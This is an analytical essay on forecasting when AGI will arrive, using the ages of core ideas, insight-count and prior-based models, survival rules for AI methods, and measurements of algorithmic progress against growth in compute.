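In a series of essays in the early 1980s, researchers argued that neural networks would need massively parallel machines. Companies and governments built some parallel computers in the following years, but most were designed for logic programming, the dominant approach to AI at the time. Those machines ran neural networks poorly. A few neural network chips appeared in the 1990s, but without a consumer market, nobody could afford to keep improving them. Gamers eventually created a consumer market for parallel chips, for reasons unrelated to neural networks, and Hooker calls the result a fluke.

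Software added to the delay. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, programming languages that handled logical expressions well but were cumbersome for neural networks. According to Hooker, no language was clearly suited to neural networks until Matlab in 1992, and better tools followed in the 2000s.

Hardware also mattered in one of Wissner-Gross's six cases, Deep Blue's result in chess. Hooker notes that chess was among the few tasks for which companies paid for specialised machines, because beating a human champion brought so much prestige. The result therefore depended on IBM's willingness to build an unusual computer, as well as on a 14-year-old algorithm and a 6-year-old collection of games. Wissner-Gross mentions hardware in his essay but did not measure its lag.

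Sometimes an idea goes unused for so long that people forget it. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer, the analytical engine, in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered several of its principles about a century later, when they had vacuum tubes to build with. According to Hooker, there is no continuous line of development from Babbage's work to modern computers.

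If an idea's lag depends on when everything else it needs becomes available, past averages are a poor guide to future lags. The transformer suited the chips that Google already had, and three years later GPT-3 was built on it. Capsule networks, another design from 2017, were meant to fix two weaknesses of convolutional networks, which cope badly with rotated objects and with the way parts fit together into wholes. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but their performance collapses on GPUs and on Google's own AI chips, which are tuned for multiplying grids of numbers. They may not be a good idea anyway, but the poor fit with these chips makes that hard to test.

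AGI could therefore use only known ideas and still be a long way off. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and that hardware made from new materials takes 10 to 20 years. Hardware companies also need a use that will last more than three years, so they tend to optimise for methods that have already succeeded. She thinks the next breakthrough may need a different combination of hardware, software and algorithm. She points to the brain, which uses about as much power as an electric shaver, needs far fewer labelled examples than deep networks and doesn't lose old skills when it learns new ones. Her examples are reasons to doubt that deep networks are the only possible route, but she acknowledges that they don't show this route will fail. She also concedes that it is hard to test whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different machines.

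### From age to forecast

Some people have used the age of past ideas to argue about the future of AI. Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did so in April 2020 on the Future of Life Institute podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*. He said that the ideas behind the previous 20 years of machine learning all seemed either fairly obvious or about 20 years old by the time they worked. Convolutional networks, for example, were around for 20 years before they did well on ImageNet.

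Shlegeris was arguing about how AGI would arrive, not when. If progress rarely depends on a sudden new idea, AI should transform the world gradually before it reaches human level, and he put the probability of that gradual course at roughly 70%. He later gave a median date for AGI of around 2040, without mentioning the age of ideas. He was also unsure how far the pattern extended beyond machine learning, because physicists sometimes "messed around for 50 years" before they understood something, and he thought someone could have invented relativity 50 years earlier. Rohin Shah, the other guest, suggested that physicists often had to wait for measurements.

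Freethink infers more directly that the next breakthrough will probably be something people have known about for a while. Neither argument shows how many of AGI's ideas are already known. We can estimate this with a simple calculation if we make the strong assumption that AGI's core ideas will have the same spread of ages as those in today's leading systems.

Suppose AGI arrives h years from now. An idea that somebody has already published will be more than h years old by then, and an idea still to come will be younger. With a stable spread of ages,

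share of AGI's ideas already known = share of today's core ideas older than h years

If AGI arrives in 2036, for instance, the ideas known today will be more than 10 years old by then. Seven of the eleven ideas in the table of DeepSeek-V4's components are already that old, so the estimate is 7 in 11, or 64%. The next table repeats the calculation for three arrival dates and three ways of compiling the list. The middle version adds the four methods that DeepSeek presented as new in V4, and the last uses the earliest dates anyone has claimed for the original eleven ideas.

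| Years until AGI | Eleven ideas, best-known papers | With V4's four new methods | Eleven ideas, earliest claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 of 11 (91%) | 10 of 15 (67%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| 10 | 7 of 11 (64%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| 30 | 4 of 11 (36%) | 4 of 15 (27%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |

The later AGI arrives, the smaller the known share will be, because researchers will have more time to replace old parts and add new ones. Shah's estimates on the podcast followed similar reasoning. He was 95% confident of a gradual course if AGI arrived within a couple of decades, but only about 80% if it took three to five decades. He said a sudden jump would need a paradigm change, and a longer wait leaves more time for one.

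The percentages are much rougher than they look. The 30-year estimate ranges from 27% to 64% depending on which ideas someone lists and how they date them. Since the original list has no ideas dated between 1992 and 2014, every arrival date from 12 to 33 years away gives the same 36%. A longer list would probably fill that gap.

Although 64% of the ideas on the list existed by early 2016, the other four had yet to be discovered. These were the transformer, learning from human preferences, chain-of-thought prompting and GRPO. A forecaster who knew then that most of the components of a 2026 model already existed would have had little idea what the model would be like, or that it would be a language model at all.

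### Most of the ideas or all of them

A system can fail because it lacks a single idea, so it matters whether all the necessary ideas are known. Hooker applies the Anna Karenina principle to breakthroughs in computing. Under this principle, an undertaking with many requirements fails if it misses any one of them.

Suppose AGI needs eleven ideas and each has a 10 in 11 chance of being known today, independently of the rest. The probability that all eleven are known is

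(10/11)¹¹ ≈ 0.35

So if AGI arrives in three years, the chance that we already have any given idea is 91%, but the chance that we have all of them is 35%. If it arrives in ten years, the chance per idea is 7 in 11, and the chance that we have all of them is less than 1%.

The result depends heavily on how many ideas are necessary. If each has the same 10 in 11 chance of already being known, the chance that all are known is 62% for five ideas and 6% for thirty. But the count depends partly on how broadly the ideas are described, since broader descriptions give a shorter list of older ideas, each more likely to be known.

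The assumption that the ideas are independent is also questionable. New ideas tend to come in groups, because a change of approach requires several at once. In the extreme case where the eleven ideas are either all known or all unknown, the probability that all are known is 91%. But the assumption of a stable age profile, taken literally, gives a probability of zero, because it implies that exactly ten of the eleven ideas in an AGI three years away are already known.

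A missing idea matters less if researchers can easily do without it. Without GRPO, the youngest of the eleven, DeepSeek could perhaps have used PPO and paid for more compute. Suppose, to pick a number, that known methods could replace a missing idea half the time. The chance that researchers have a given idea or a substitute for it rises from 10 in 11 to 21 in 22, and the chance that they have all they need rises from 35% to about 60%. The state-space model that caught up with a transformer is a reason to think substitutes are fairly common. If they are, some of the ideas on the list were not strictly necessary.

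In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Gleave thought it somewhat unlikely that AI would leap ahead once a collection of specialised systems covered nearly every task, with the full collection far more powerful than half of it. He reasoned that people could usually do the tasks that the systems could not. A company might make good money from AI that does ten jobs in eleven and leaves the last to its staff. Whether such AI counts as AGI depends on how much of all cognitive work the eleventh job represents.

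### An unstable profile and an unknown date

The assumption that the age profile is stable has a weak record. Wissner-Gross's first two algorithm lags, 10 and 14 years, average 12. Someone who in 1997 expected that average to continue would have underestimated the lag for GoogLeNet in 2014 by 13 years, then overestimated the lag for GPT-3. The lag of a single algorithm is a cruder measure than the ages of all a system's components, but these lags give no sign that the age profile is constant.

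It is hard to say whether the ideas in leading systems will get older or younger. Laboratories can now try a promising idea within weeks, so they may adopt useful ideas sooner after publication, which would make the mix younger. But developers have invested heavily in chips and software that suit existing methods, which makes unusual ideas expensive to test and encourages developers to keep using old ones.

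A change of approach, such as the ones Gleave listed when he doubted that deep learning would lead to AGI, would change which ideas the leading systems use, but those ideas would not necessarily be newer. When neural networks took over image recognition in 2012, the approach was new to the leading systems, but the ideas behind it were mostly from the 1980s. AGI could likewise depend on a method that was published years ago and that hardly anyone uses now.

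The essay *Foom & Doom 1* predicts much more abrupt progress. It expects some future approach to AI to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with only 0–30 person-years of research. Thirty researchers could do that much work in a year. The essay says that *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes millions of person-years for the same progress. If the prediction is right, the decisive idea could have a lag of months, and the ages of the parts in today's language models would be almost no guide to it.

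The essay calls this belief unusual and very different from what happened with language models. None of the achievements above went from irrelevance to success with so little work. Even the transformer, which succeeded quickly, drew on earlier research into attention and needed several years of scaling before GPT-3. The prediction therefore rests on theoretical reasons for expecting the next approach to be different. The history of lags is only moderate evidence against it, because nobody has yet built anything like the system it describes.

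Even a perfectly stable profile would not show when AGI will arrive, because the calculation starts from an assumed arrival date. A forecaster who expects AGI in 3 years gets a 91% share of known ideas, and one who expects it in 30 years gets 36%, even if both accept every date in the table. The first forecaster's share is high only because they assumed an early arrival, so it is not evidence for one.

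The reverse calculation would require knowing what share of AGI's ideas researchers already have, and nobody can list the components of a system that doesn't exist. The ages of today's ideas are also weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. DeepSeek-V4 would contain the same mixture of old and new parts whether AGI was going to arrive in 2029 or 2056, so that mixture should barely change the relative odds of those two years.

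We can't date AGI from lags either, even if we are certain that every idea it needs has already been published. Long lags make that plausible, but they also mean that published ideas can go unused for a long time. If the last necessary idea appeared in 2017 and has Wissner-Gross's average lag of 18 years, it will lead to AGI in 2035. If it appeared this year, the same lag gives 2044, while a lag of three years, like the one between the transformer and GPT-3, gives 2029.

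## Forecasts from counting insights and changes of approach

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research group, published an interactive model in which the user guesses the share of ideas needed for AGI that researchers have already found. The model turns the guess into a forecast on the assumption that researchers will keep finding ideas at the same pace as since 1945. The group later released a revised version.

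### The insights model

The Median Group began by listing major technical insights in the history of AI and who discovered each. It defined an insight as an advance in understanding that lets a system do more without using more resources. It left computing power out of its model because it thought computing power would not keep AI improving without such insights.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes the next steps in a review of published forecasts. The Median Group counted discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, the memory network from Schmidhuber's group. It then fitted a straight line to the data since 1945. A straight line means the same number of new insights every year, so the wait for AGI follows from the fraction already found:

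years to wait = years of discovery so far × (fraction still missing ÷ fraction found)

The table works this out for a user in 2018, 73 years after 1945. For simplicity it ignores insights from before 1945.

| Fraction of insights found by 2018 | Years to wait | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 219 | 2237 |
| 50% | 73 | 2091 |
| 80% | 18 | 2036 |
| 90% | 8 | 2026 |

The formula does not use the number of insights, so a list of 50 entries and a list of 500 give the same date as long as both grew steadily from 1945. The list supports only the claim that growth has been steady. The date comes from the user's guess, so two users who agree about every entry can still get dates two centuries apart.

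Few people would claim to know the fraction exactly, so the model also accepts a probability distribution. One option is a Pareto distribution, which leaves a lot of room for the possibility that AGI needs far more insights than anyone has found so far. Combined with steady discovery, it gives

chance of no AGI within t years = (a ÷ (a + t))^α

Here a is the number of years of discovery so far, and a lower α puts more weight on very large totals. If α is 1, a forecast made in 2018 gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, since 1 − 73/91 is about 0.20.

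Epoch AI reports a much later forecast for the model, with a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, and a median after the year 3000. An α of 0.23 reproduces these percentages to within one point and puts the median around 3430. The Median Group may have used other settings, but this one shows roughly what such late dates require. It implies an 85% chance that researchers in 2018 had found less than half of the insights, and even odds that they had found less than 5%. Someone who thinks the field was further along has no reason to accept the dates, even if the list of insights is good.

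### What a count of insights assumes

A running total measures progress only if the entries are roughly comparable. *More Insight Timelines*, a short post that praises the Median Group's list, describes it as going back to China's Han Dynasty, about 2,000 years ago. The entry that old is probably the method for solving simultaneous equations that Chinese mathematicians had worked out by then, and it is hard to compare its importance with that of LSTMs. The post proposes a similar list for AI alignment that includes judgements about relative importance. Weighting the insights this way would help here too, but it would add more opinion, and someone could choose weights that make the trend look straighter or more curved.

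Entries from before 1945 also affect the forecast dates. If a quarter of the listed insights are that old, only three quarters were found since then, which lowers the estimated pace. A user who thinks the field is halfway to AGI would then forecast another 97 years instead of 73.

Hindsight may partly explain the straight line. The LSTM appeared in 1997, but its big successes in speech recognition and translation came in the 2010s, so someone compiling the list in 2000 could easily have left it out. If such lists always miss the newest insights, insights could be accumulating faster even when the total seems to grow steadily.

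Epoch AI sees reasons to doubt that the rate of discovery will stay constant. Researchers may have found the easy insights first, so that later ones take longer, or growing investment in research may speed up discovery. For the user who thinks the field is halfway, the remaining insights take 73 years at the present pace, but 39 years if the yearly number of discoveries grows by 3% a year. If it shrinks by 2% a year, researchers never find them all, because their future discoveries equal only 50 years of discoveries at the present pace.

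The model also treats the number of insights AGI needs as fixed. Any AGI will depend on a finite number of ideas, but there may be several ways to build one, and researchers only have to complete the way that needs the fewest. More compute can also replace an idea, as it perhaps could have for GRPO. If cheaper computing keeps making ideas unnecessary, the number required will fall while researchers work towards it. The Median Group rules this out by separating insights from computing power.

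AGI also does not need everything on the list. The LSTM, which the exercise uses as its yardstick, is not among the main components of DeepSeek-V4. But unneeded entries don't change the forecast date if they make up the same share of past and future discoveries, because removing them reduces the total and the pace of discovery by the same proportion.

The opposite problem is more serious. In the model, AGI arrives when the count reaches a certain number, whichever insights make up that number. A real system might need particular insights, in which case AGI can't arrive until the last of them is found. Suppose ten are missing and each takes 20 years to find on average, independently of the others. On average, researchers will find the first five in about 13 years and all ten in about 59. An observer who saw the first five arrive and assumed the same pace would continue would expect all ten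 after about 26 years, which is 33 years too early.

### Counting effort instead of ideas

A forecaster can avoid the problems of a list by not making one. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes an imaginary person who went into isolation in 1956, the year usually given for the start of AI research. The only news this person gets is a yearly update on how much effort has gone into AI and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asks what probability they should have assigned in 2021 to AGI arriving by a given year. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

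He starts with Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for events that have never happened or have always happened. He treats each year of research as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. After 64 failures, from 1957 to 2020, the rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1 in 66. It gives a 20% chance of AGI within 16 years, by the end of 2036. The insights model gave the same figure with an α of 1, because the two formulas are almost identical.

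Davidson rejects this answer. Before any attempts, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success at 50%, so in 1956 it would have given even odds of AGI within a year and 91% within ten. He replaces the 50% with a chance chosen by looking at comparable projects, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He favours something between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If the chance in the first year is 1 in X, and n years have gone by without AGI, his preferred version comes to

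chance of no AGI in the next t years = (X + n − 1) ÷ (X + n − 1 + t)

With X at 300, n at 64 and t at 16, this is 363 ÷ 379, which leaves a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The 64 years of failure lower the chance for the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson concludes that past failure is weak evidence against AGI by 2036, and that anyone whose estimate is below about 5% must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

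Davidson's central figure doubles to 8% if an attempt is defined as a percentage increase in the total work researchers have done, instead of a period of calendar time. It reaches 15% if attempts are defined as increases in the compute used for the largest systems, because he expected compute to grow quickly, which would mean many attempts in a few years. His overall estimate combines all three definitions with a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other assumptions he finds plausible give between 1% and 18% by 2036.

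In Davidson's view, the framework depends only on how it spreads probability over the total effort required, so it does not matter that researchers do not build AGI by drawing lots every year. He argues that the formulas can describe a wide enough range of such spreads. He also tries versions in which researchers must achieve several separate goals, either at the same time or one after another, which brings the framework close to the Median Group's. These versions make AGI less likely in the first decades of research but give similar probabilities for 2036, because they do not assume how many of the goals researchers had already achieved by 2020.

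Davidson's formula deliberately leaves out progress. He offers the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust with other evidence, and for that purpose it is better than the insights model, since it doesn't require a number that nobody has. But forecasts now have to depend mostly on the adjustment. By the calendar version of the formula, the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 4.2% at the end of 2020 to 2.6% at the end of 2026, only because the formula counts the six years in between as failures, even though they produced ChatGPT and the reasoning models.

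Epoch AI's review covers both forecasts alongside Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model. That model uses comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much compute AGI would need, then projects when someone could afford that much.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights model | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% |

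Epoch AI thinks that the very late dates in forecasts like the first two most likely represent futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. A compute projection doesn't include such futures unless somebody adds them, so a large part of the gap between 8% and 47% comes from how each forecaster treats missing ideas. When members of Epoch AI's team weighted five models by how much they trusted them, they gave on average 50% to biological anchors, 28% to Davidson's priors and 3% to the insights model. The 3% seems fair for the insights model as a way to produce dates.

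### How often the field changes its approach

Another way to estimate the chance of a new method is to look at how often the whole field has changed its approach. Gleave's remark about fashions in AI relied on this history. Hao, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, tried to measure it in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (January 2019). Hao drew on 25 years of research and concluded that the era of deep learning might be coming to an end.

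*MIT Technology Review* tracked which words appeared over the years in the abstracts of every paper in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, up to 18 November 2018. An excerpt in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, lists among the main trends a shift towards machine learning around the turn of the century and a later rise in neural networks. *MIT Technology Review analyzed 16,625 papers* (Leonhard, 2019) quotes a passage that describes the biggest change as the move away from knowledge-based systems, which people had tried to build by writing down human knowledge as rules. Of the 100 most frequent words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" were among those that declined most, while "data", "network" and "performance" were among those that grew most.

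These counts did not show deep learning in decline. The prediction came from the longer history, in which ideas compete every decade until, once in a while, "a switch flips" and the whole field converges on one of them. Risk & Insurance's *MIT Researched 16,625 Papers on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) said that such shifts come about once a decade and that another was due in the 2020s. Robitzki, a reporter at the website Futurism, noted that the analysis did not predict what would replace deep learning, which could be an old technique that finally succeeds or something completely new.

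The magazine seems to have softened the article's subtitle after publication. The blog Climateer Investing copied the subtitle on the day the article came out, and in that version the era of deep learning "is coming to an end". A printout from January 2022 has "may come to an end".

Deep learning has since taken over more of AI. DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 are all deep neural networks. The closed laboratories publish less, but nobody has given a good reason to think their leading models are anything else. After 2018 the field moved from game-playing systems to language models and then to reasoning models, all within deep learning. A new count of words would probably reflect these changes. The prediction could still hold if the arrival of large language models counts as the shift of the 2020s, but then it would have little bearing on whether AGI needs a method outside deep learning.

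The failure so far is weaker evidence than it looks. If changes of approach arrive at random, once a decade on average, the chance of seeing none in the seven years from 2019 to 2026 is 50%. The chance of none in the 14 years since 2012 is 25%, which is low but not very surprising. The same assumption gives deep learning a 37% chance of lasting another ten years. The rate of one per decade is the weak point, because a period of 25 years contains only two or three changes of this size, and historians could divide the earlier decades in other ways. Word counts also measure what researchers write about, which can change faster than what works. The artificial intelligence section of arXiv gives only a partial view of the field, because many deep learning papers go in the separate sections for machine learning and computer vision.

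### A rule for survival

A simpler estimate needs only the age of an approach. If something has lasted a years so far,

chance that it lasts another t years = a ÷ (a + t)

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made this kind of reasoning well known in 1993. If an observer comes across something at a random moment in its life, the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It will last at least another t years only if that fraction is no more than a ÷ (a + t), where a is its current age in years. The chance of this is also a ÷ (a + t), so it has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it has lasted already.

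This is the Median Group's formula with α set to 1, applied to how long a method lasts instead of the time until AGI. The next table uses it for five starting dates, with ages as of 2026.

| Approach and starting date | 3 more years | 10 more years | 30 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent, 1951 | 96% | 88% | 71% |
| Backpropagation, 1986 | 93% | 80% | 57% |
| Deep learning, from its breakthrough in 2012 | 82% | 58% | 32% |
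| Transformer, 2017 | 75% | 47% | 23% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 40% | 17% | 6% |

The broad, old ideas come out as the most durable, which fits what DeepSeek has kept and replaced in its own models. But the forecast for "today's methods" depends on which row is used to define them. If AGI were built in 2036 with gradient descent but without transformers, today's methods would have survived by the first row's definition but not by the fourth's.

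The rule makes sense when the age is nearly all that anyone knows and nothing is special about the moment of asking. It fails badly where people know typical lifespans. By the rule, a 90-year-old has a 90% chance of living another ten years and a one-year-old only 9%. Nobody has a table of lifespans for AI methods, so the rule is less absurd there.

A bigger worry is that people ask how long deep learning will last because it is booming. If they tend to ask near the peak of a fashion, the rule overestimates the chance of survival. But forecasters know much more about deep learning than its age. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips that suit it, many well-funded teams keep improving it, and no rival approach is close to matching it on language. This knowledge justifies putting its chance of surviving three more years well above the rule's 82%. It is much less useful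 for a thirty-year forecast, where the rule's 32% is a reasonable starting point.

The rule also assumes that an approach is in use for one continuous period. Neural networks fell out of favour and came back, so an observer in 1995 could have declared them finished and seemed right for more than a decade.

The 58% is the probability that deep learning will still lead the field in 2036. It is also the probability that AGI will use deep learning only if AGI arrives in ten years and its date doesn't depend on whether somebody finds a better method. Deep learning could still lead in 2036 with AGI far off. And if a better method replaces it in 2030, AGI might come sooner because of the replacement.

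### The transformer bet

Two machine learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a bet on one row of that table. Frankle bet that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language, and Rush bet against it. The terms are listed on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money betting market that mirrors their wager.

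Forecasters have mostly sided with Frankle, though by very different margins. In April 2026 the Manifold market stood at 64%. A similar question on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people compete on accuracy, stood at 98% in October 2025, up from 90% that February (*Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*, 2024). Only 19 people had contributed to the 98% forecast. In April 2026 the survival rule gave the transformer a 92% chance of lasting until January.

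The gap between 64% and 98% probably comes more from the wording than from the technology. "Transformer-like" could cover a great deal. A strict judge might refuse to call Kimi K3 a transformer, because most of its layers use linear attention. With closed models, a judge could not inspect the design. One trader on Manifold said he had stopped betting against the transformer because he expected researchers to mostly abandon the search for new architectures and work on training methods such as GRPO. If he is right, the transformer will remain dominant partly because few people are trying to replace it.

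The survival rule can be given a small test with an older Metaculus question, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), which asked in July 2020 about language modelling in December 2025. The transformer was three years old when the question was posed, and the rule gave it a 37% chance of still being state of the art by the later date. By August 2025 forecasters put the chance at 90%, and that year's leading open models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were transformers. One outcome with a 37% chance doesn't refute the rule, but a forecaster in 2020 who considered what transformers could do, and how much money was about to go into them, could have done better than the rule.

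Another market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, is about AGI directly and stood at 44% in February 2026. Under its broad definition, a transformer is any model that passes information between parts of the input mostly through attention, including linear attention, so Kimi K3 would qualify. The survival rule gives the same 44% if AGI arrives in about 2037, but the traders did not have to agree on a date. Those who expect AGI in 2029 should give the transformer a much better chance than those who expect it in 2045, so the price reflects opinions about both the method and timelines.

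## How much progress came from new ideas and how much from scale

A list of insights may count the transformer and a small change to an optimizer as one entry each. Researchers can compare the two better by working out how much compute each saves. For a given result, a method that needs only a tenth of the usual compute is equivalent to having ten times as much compute. Algorithmic progress is the product of these savings, and measuring it gives some idea of how much of AI's progress came from better methods and how much from more compute.

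### Measuring the savings

Researchers measure compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab trains two models by the same method in 2022. The first uses 10²³ FLOP and scores 40 on a test. The second uses 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 50, so ten times the compute adds 10 points. In 2024, a model trained by a newer method uses 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 60. The old method would have needed 10²⁵ FLOP for that score if its trend had continued. The newer method therefore needs a tenth of the compute, which over two years is an efficiency gain of about 3.2 times per year.

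With many models, researchers fit an equation such as

score = k × log₁₀(compute) + quality of methods

where k is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute buys. They then convert the yearly rise in quality into compute:

yearly saving = 10^(yearly rise in quality ÷ k)

In the example, quality rises by 5 points a year and k is 10, which implies a saving of 3.2 times a year. If k were really 5, the same scores would imply a saving of 10 times a year, so an error of a factor of two in k changes the estimated saving by a factor of about three.

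"Quality" here means whatever the growth in compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output left after accounting for labour and capital. Quality therefore includes better training data, more careful tuning and practice on the test itself, as well as any new ideas.

### From 3 times a year to 60

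The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). At that rate, the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 3 each year and about 22,000 over the whole period. Training compute grew by a factor of about 10 million over roughly the same years. Measured in factors of ten, better methods contributed a little under 40% of the combined growth.

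Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, so that even models that share no benchmarks can be compared. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores about 50% on it. The best models rose by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The paper's main estimate of algorithmic progress from this scale is a factor of 6 a year.

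*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a simpler method. For each of 13 levels of capability, it tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach that level and draws a line through the records. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgement.

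| Estimate | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× after a later update of the data |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, direct observation | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| MIRI, overall judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× |

The direct observation in the third row uses much the same method as MIRI's, and Ho and colleagues put it in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* objects that Ho and colleagues' main method relies on even less data, since they estimated k from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, answered in the comments that the real problem was the spread of MIRI's results. The individual lines in those results fall by anything from 2 to 30,000 times a year. In one case, xAI's Grok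 3 was the first model to reach a level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, though nobody had improved AI's methods that much in a week.

Even so, Shah agreed that 3 times a year was too low for the quantity MIRI was measuring, and the two sides made similar predictions. MIRI's author predicted that by September 2026, matching a DeepSeek model from a year earlier would take 20 times less compute, and Shah predicted about 13 times less.

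MIRI's rate describes catching up with existing models, which is easier than advancing the frontier. A laboratory can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities using about 3% of the compute. Reproducing known abilities this way takes little compute, but somebody must first build the larger model. MIRI's figures are therefore good evidence of how quickly abilities spread, but not of how quickly new ones appear.

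The slower estimates have problems too. Ho and colleagues assumed in 2024 that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. In a post for Epoch AI, one of them accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower if this assumption is wrong. The post's best guess is growth of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

If methods became 10 times more efficient every year, they would have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models don't look different enough to account for that much improvement. DeepSeek-V3 has a mixture of experts and newer forms of attention, but both are transformers that learn to predict text. Either the rate is wrong or something besides a stream of new ideas is producing the gains.

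### Swapping out the parts

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much it matters. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran ablations on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

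| Modern component | Older alternative | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| Adam optimizer | Plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding of 2017 | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a formula inside the units | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | Layer normalization | 1.09× |
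| Newer schedule for the step size | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

None of these reaches 2, and together they save less compute than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with older choices for everything in the table except the optimizer. Multiplying the separate savings predicts that the modern version should need 3.55 times less compute, but it needed only 1.33 times less. They suggest that old parts work worse in a new design than they did among other old parts, which would explain why separate ablations exaggerate the combined savings.

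They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before 2017. Even at this small scale, the LSTM needed 7.9 times more compute. Including generous figures from other studies for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of cutting text into tokens brings the total to about 76 times, still far short of 22,000.

### Gains that grow with compute

The missing savings appeared when they trained both designs at a range of sizes. Text is partly unpredictable, so a model's loss can only fall to a certain floor. Above that floor, both designs followed the same kind of curve:

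loss above the floor = A × compute^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times more compute removed 19% of the transformer's remaining loss and 14% of the LSTM's. To match the transformer's gain from a tenfold increase in compute, the LSTM needs about a 24-fold increase, so its disadvantage grows by a factor of 2.4 each time the transformer's compute grows tenfold. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at the weakest performance level compared, and 29 times as much at a stronger one. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the later refinements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

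A second change that became more valuable with scale was a correction to how developers split extra compute between model size and training text. It added no new component to the model. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model. With ten times more compute, their rule makes the model about 5.4 times larger and the training text only 1.9 times longer. Two years later, a DeepMind team that trained a model called Chinchilla found that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate.

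The curves give the following breakdown when extended to 2023 training budgets, about 10²² FLOP. The savings multiply, so they are easier to compare as doublings, which add.

| Change since the LSTM | Compute saved | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
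| Total | about 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, tokenization, many small ideas or errors in their curves could explain the difference.

The main reason for caution is possible error in the curves. The largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extend the trend by a factor of 100,000. If the gap between the exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total falls to 485 or rises to about 36,000. Under a less favourable way of extending the curves, it could be anywhere from 17 to 2 million. A better-tuned LSTM might also close some of the gap, because few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, while the field spent years learning to scale transformers. The exact shares are therefore not very reliable, but the finding that one architecture matters far more than the later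 refinements is more so, because it was already visible in the range tested and the two large changes still accounted for most of the savings in every variation tried.

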